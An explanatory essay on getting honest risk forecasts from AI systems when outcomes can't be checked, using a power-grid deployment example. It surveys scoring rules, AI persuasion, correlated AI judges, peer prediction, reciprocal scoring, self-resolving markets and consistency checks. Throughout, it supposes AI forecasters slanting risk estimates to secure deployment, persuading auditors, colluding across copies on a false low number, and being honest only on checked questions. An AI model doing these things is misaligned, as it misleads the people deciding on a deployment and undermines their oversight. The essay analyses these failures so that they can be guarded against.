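A forecaster scored against a panel's verdict under a proper scoring rule does best by predicting the verdict. Suppose the panel condemns 30% of the systems that would cause a blackout and 2% of those that wouldn't. A forecaster that believes the risk of a blackout is 10% puts the probability that the panel will condemn the system at 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 4.8%. It reports 4.8% rather than 10%, and the company deploys the system.

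If the company knew both of the panel's error rates, it could work backward from 4.8% to 10%. But to measure those rates, it would need many similar systems whose effects it already knew.

The forecaster could also influence the verdict if the panel reads its reasoning. Suppose the panel is equally likely to rule either way, so an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.25. If the forecaster can write an argument that makes one ruling 95% likely, its expected score rises to about −0.05. The expected score is the same whichever ruling it argues for, so even a small stake in deployment would determine which one it chooses.

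AI systems are now good at this kind of argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

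In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

The participants in their experiments were members of the public discussing policy, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them, so the results don't show how much an AI could change the views of a panel of engineers. The AI's advantage over the human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

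The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers made it write replies as short and as slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A panel could therefore limit the length of the forecaster's argument, but both the AI and the debaters still moved opinions by almost ten points under those limits.

### Panels of AI judges

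The company might replace the engineers with AI judges and ask ten of them to vote. If the judges made independent errors, a large majority would be strong evidence. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

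n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the ten judges, this gives about 3.5. Even a hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure of 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes from nine judges. The best judge alone was more accurate than the panel, because the majority vote diluted its judgment with redundant votes from weaker judges.

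The problem of models making the same mistakes may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved.

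The forecaster may share these errors. If it and the judges all overlook how the grid system would behave during a storm, the verdict will match the forecast and the forecaster will receive a good score for a mistake. Hossain and colleagues recommend first using trusted examples to choose the voting method, but the company has few of those for deadly blackouts.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

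Another approach, called peer prediction, is to score forecasters against each other's forecasts. The company can then pay them the same way whether or not it deploys the system, and whether or not a blackout follows.

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The main part of the score is

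log(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part rewards accurate predictions of the other answers.

Suppose the company asks 1,000 engineers whether the grid system is dangerous. If 30% say yes, but the engineers predicted on average that 20% would, each "yes" earns log(30/20), or about 0.41 points, and each "no" earns log(70/80), or about −0.13.

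An engineer who thinks the system is dangerous can treat her own opinion as evidence that others have seen the same warning signs. She expects "yes" to be more common than the others predict, so "yes" is her best answer. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, assuming a large group whose members share the same prior beliefs and draw the same conclusions when they hold the same opinion. Later research found that the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But it rewards people for stating their opinions, and most of the engineers could be honest and still be wrong.

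Copies of one model differ too little for the method to work well. If every copy answers "no" and predicts that every other copy will too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and each copy scores log(1), or zero. In the zero-sum version, the copies' total score is always zero, so honesty can't raise it. If the copies have even a small shared stake in deployment, they do better as a group by giving whichever answer gets the system deployed.

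### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method. The organizer divides good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

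Agreement on a lazy answer is also an equilibrium. If every forecaster expects the others to give the first number that an internet search turns up, each does best by giving it too. This equilibrium disappears if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always work hard, and expects all hard-working forecasters to reach the same answer.

A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. Prizes were based on Brier scores in one group and reciprocal scores in another, and were awarded at random in a control group. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, the Brier group did slightly better.

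This result may not apply to the grid question. The people in the reciprocal group had to match a panel of superforecasters who were competing for prizes based on what happened, so their scores still depended indirectly on real outcomes. On a question without an outcome, the panel's forecasts would have no such check.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. They told the forecasters to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Otherwise, a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments impose mandates when the situation is already bad. For the grid company, leaving out the date would instead make a blackout look less likely. If the company will deploy the system only after successful final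 tests, a blackout is less likely "if we deploy" than "if we deploy tomorrow", before those tests are done.

Most of the safeguards fail when the forecasters are copies of one model. Karger and colleagues worry that forecasters who expect the other group to be biased will bias their own forecasts to match, and they recommend choosing people with strong track records. But each copy can predict the other copies' bias from its own, and a track record covers only questions that have resolved. They also recommend keeping the teams anonymous so that friends can't coordinate, but copies can give the same answer without communicating.

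Suppose the copies believe the risk is 10% but all report 2%. Each matches the other group's median exactly and gets a perfect score, while a copy that reported 10% would be eight percentage points off and score worse. An honest forecaster could gain by exposing its rivals' lie if scoring were zero-sum and based on actual outcomes, but reciprocal scoring penalizes it for disagreeing with them.

### Letting the last forecast stand in for the outcome

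*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters take turns and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The organizer then pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and pays each of the others according to how much their forecast improved on the previous one, treating the final forecast as if it were the outcome.

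The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts as well as its own evidence, so its forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. But forecasters can score better when the outcome is more certain, so an earlier forecaster could gain by misleading the final one into a forecast closer to 0 or 100%.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that this influence shrinks exponentially with the number of later forecasters who have evidence of their own. With enough later forecasters, honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose each forecaster privately runs a test of the grid system that gives the right answer 70% of the time. By their formula, with 45 later forecasters, an earlier one can't expect to shift the final forecast by more than one percentage point.

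The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, share the same prior beliefs, and have evidence with independent errors. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design empirically.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, casts doubt on the cruder approach of closing an ordinary prediction market and paying out at its final price. Such a market is a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what a share is worth. The survey mentions a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organizers had to settle this way because the replications took too long. The market's predictions were right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected payouts to depend on the real results.

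If 45 copies of a model have all read the same test reports, the later copies have no more evidence than the first. Each copy scores zero for repeating the previous forecast, whether that forecast is honest or slanted. The company could give each copy private evidence by showing it different test results. But if the model tends to understate the danger of whatever it reads, every forecast will be too low, including the final one that determines the scores.

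*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model as judge. Its theorems show that a model loses by deceiving alone, but they don't cover models that deceive together. Using models from different developers would make a shared slant less likely, though the evidence on correlated errors suggests it wouldn't make the models independent.

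### Checking whether the probabilities fit together

The company can also look for contradictions in a single forecaster's answers. Suppose the forecaster gives a 4% chance that the grid system will cause a deadly blackout and, when asked separately, a 90% chance that it won't. If it sold bets paying a dollar at those prices, someone could buy both for 94 cents and be certain to collect a dollar. At least one of the forecasts must be wrong, and the company can tell without waiting ten years.

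Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automated test. Their program generates logically related questions, asks the forecaster each one separately, and calculates the profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

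−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero when a and b add up to 100%. For the answers of 4% and 90%, it is about 0.015. They count any profit above 0.01 as a failure, and answers of 50% and 60% give roughly that much.

They used ten checks of this kind. One of the others requires the chance of a software flaw, multiplied by the chance of a blackout given a flaw, to equal the chance of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites more than half the time.

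More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between failures on the conditional check and worse Brier scores was 0.92. Other checks were much less informative about accuracy, and on questions based on news articles, failures on the check on opposites were correlated with slightly better Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

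Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster could pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

More recent systems still give contradictory answers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. They then trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and reconcile the answers. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. But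 the second model learned partly from questions with known answers, which the grid company doesn't have.

### Why a slanted forecaster can pass

Consistency checks can't detect a slant that affects all the answers in a coordinated way. Here are two sets of forecasts for the grid system:

| Question | Honest forecast | Slanted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software have a serious flaw? | 20% | 13.9% |
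| If it has a flaw, will there be a deadly blackout? | 45% | 14.1% |
| If it has no flaw, will there be a deadly blackout? | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| Will there be a deadly blackout? | 10% | 2.2% |

Both columns pass every check. The second comes from making each possible future that includes a blackout one-fifth as likely relative to the rest, then rescaling the total to 100%. The resulting probabilities are consistent with one another, but they describe a different world, where blackouts are less likely.

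A forecaster doesn't need to plan this. If it received scores after only one blackout in five but after every blackout-free period, it would score best by giving exactly these answers. Each is the correct probability given that someone will score the forecast, and such probabilities are always consistent with one another.

The company could catch this slant by auditing the software of many similar systems, since 20% of them would have flaws instead of the predicted 13.9%. But a forecaster could report the honest 20% for a flaw and understate only the chance that a flaw leads to a blackout. If it reported 9% for that instead of 45%, and 0.25% for a blackout without a flaw, its overall forecast would be 2%. The audit would confirm the 20% but miss the error, because the company can't check the chance that a flaw leads to a blackout.

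Consistency checks are more useful against a slant that appears only when something depends on the answer. The company could test for such a slant by varying what depends on the answer, as in the kind of experiment described earlier. A forecaster that guessed the question's purpose in every version could still pass.

### Does a good record on other questions help?

Suppose the forecaster is well calibrated on 1,000 resolved questions about power cuts, industrial accidents and software failures. This is good reason to think that it can read technical reports and weigh evidence, and that it doesn't understate every risk. It will probably use much the same reasoning on the grid question.

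The model's honesty may also carry over to questions nobody can check. To be honest only on questions that someone will check, it would have to learn to recognize them, which it wouldn't need to do if it were always honest. It had little opportunity to learn this if its training questions gave no clue about which ones would resolve.

But as with a tendency to steer, the company can't use good results to tell these two models apart, because both would give the same answers to the 1,000 questions. If the company thought beforehand that a consistently honest model was nine times as likely as a selectively honest one, it should still think so afterward. More resolved questions of the same kind would give the company more confidence in the forecaster's skill but leave those odds unchanged.

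The grid question is also easy to recognize because it concerns an AI system and a distant deadline, and the company may have described the decision that depends on the answer. Even an honest forecaster may be less skilled at such questions. In the tournament on existential risk, accuracy on short-run questions didn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

Good calibration therefore shows skill on the questions in the forecaster's record. It is evidence of honesty on the grid question only if the forecaster had the same incentives when it answered those questions. It didn't if it had no stake in them and no decision depended on them.

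The company could try to build a more relevant record by dividing the deployment into trials at single substations, with backup power, and letting the forecaster's answer decide whether each trial goes ahead. The results would arrive within months. Because a failed trial would do little harm, the company could also run some of the trials that the forecaster advised against. If a stake in deployment distorts the forecaster's answers, the distortion should then begin to show.

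This takes many trials when failures are rare. If each trial had a 10% risk of failure, 29 trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. To rule out a 1% risk with the same confidence, the company would need 299 trials without a failure. The incentives still wouldn't be identical, because a forecaster with a small stake in each trial might have a much larger one in the national deployment.

### What a user would need to know

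To judge how much weight to give the forecaster's answer, the company would need to know how its developer trained it:

- Did the developer score its forecasts on events that were already over, on live events that the forecasts could affect, or on the verdicts of judges?
- Did the training questions leave out disasters, canceled projects or questions that had not yet resolved?
- Did the developer choose among versions by their live results or by customers' approval?
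- What else did the developer reward, and could that have given the model a preference for deployment or for its own continued use?

For a predictor like Scientist AI, the developer would have to document that none of its training depended on the effects of its answers.

The company would also need to know how the forecaster can influence events. A forecaster that returns only a number has less influence than one that writes a long argument for the panel, and much less than one with access to the grid's software. The company should ask whether other copies of the forecaster have such access, and whether the grid system, the forecaster and any AI judges share an underlying model. If they share a model, their agreement is weak evidence that the grid system is safe.

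The company already knows some of the remaining facts because they concern its own use of the answer: whether the forecaster has seen the 5% threshold, what happens after a rejection, and who will investigate a blackout. It can also work out how large an error would change its decision. If the engineers estimate a 40% risk from their own tests, a forecast of 2% shouldn't be enough to get the system deployed, but if they estimate 6%, a bias of little more than one percentage point could change the decision.

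Finally, the company would need to know which parts of the forecaster's reasoning its engineers can check. If the forecaster reports a fault in the software that shuts down overloaded lines, the engineers can try to reproduce it, and their result doesn't depend on the forecaster's incentives. If the forecaster reports that it found no faults, they have to rely on its skill and honesty.
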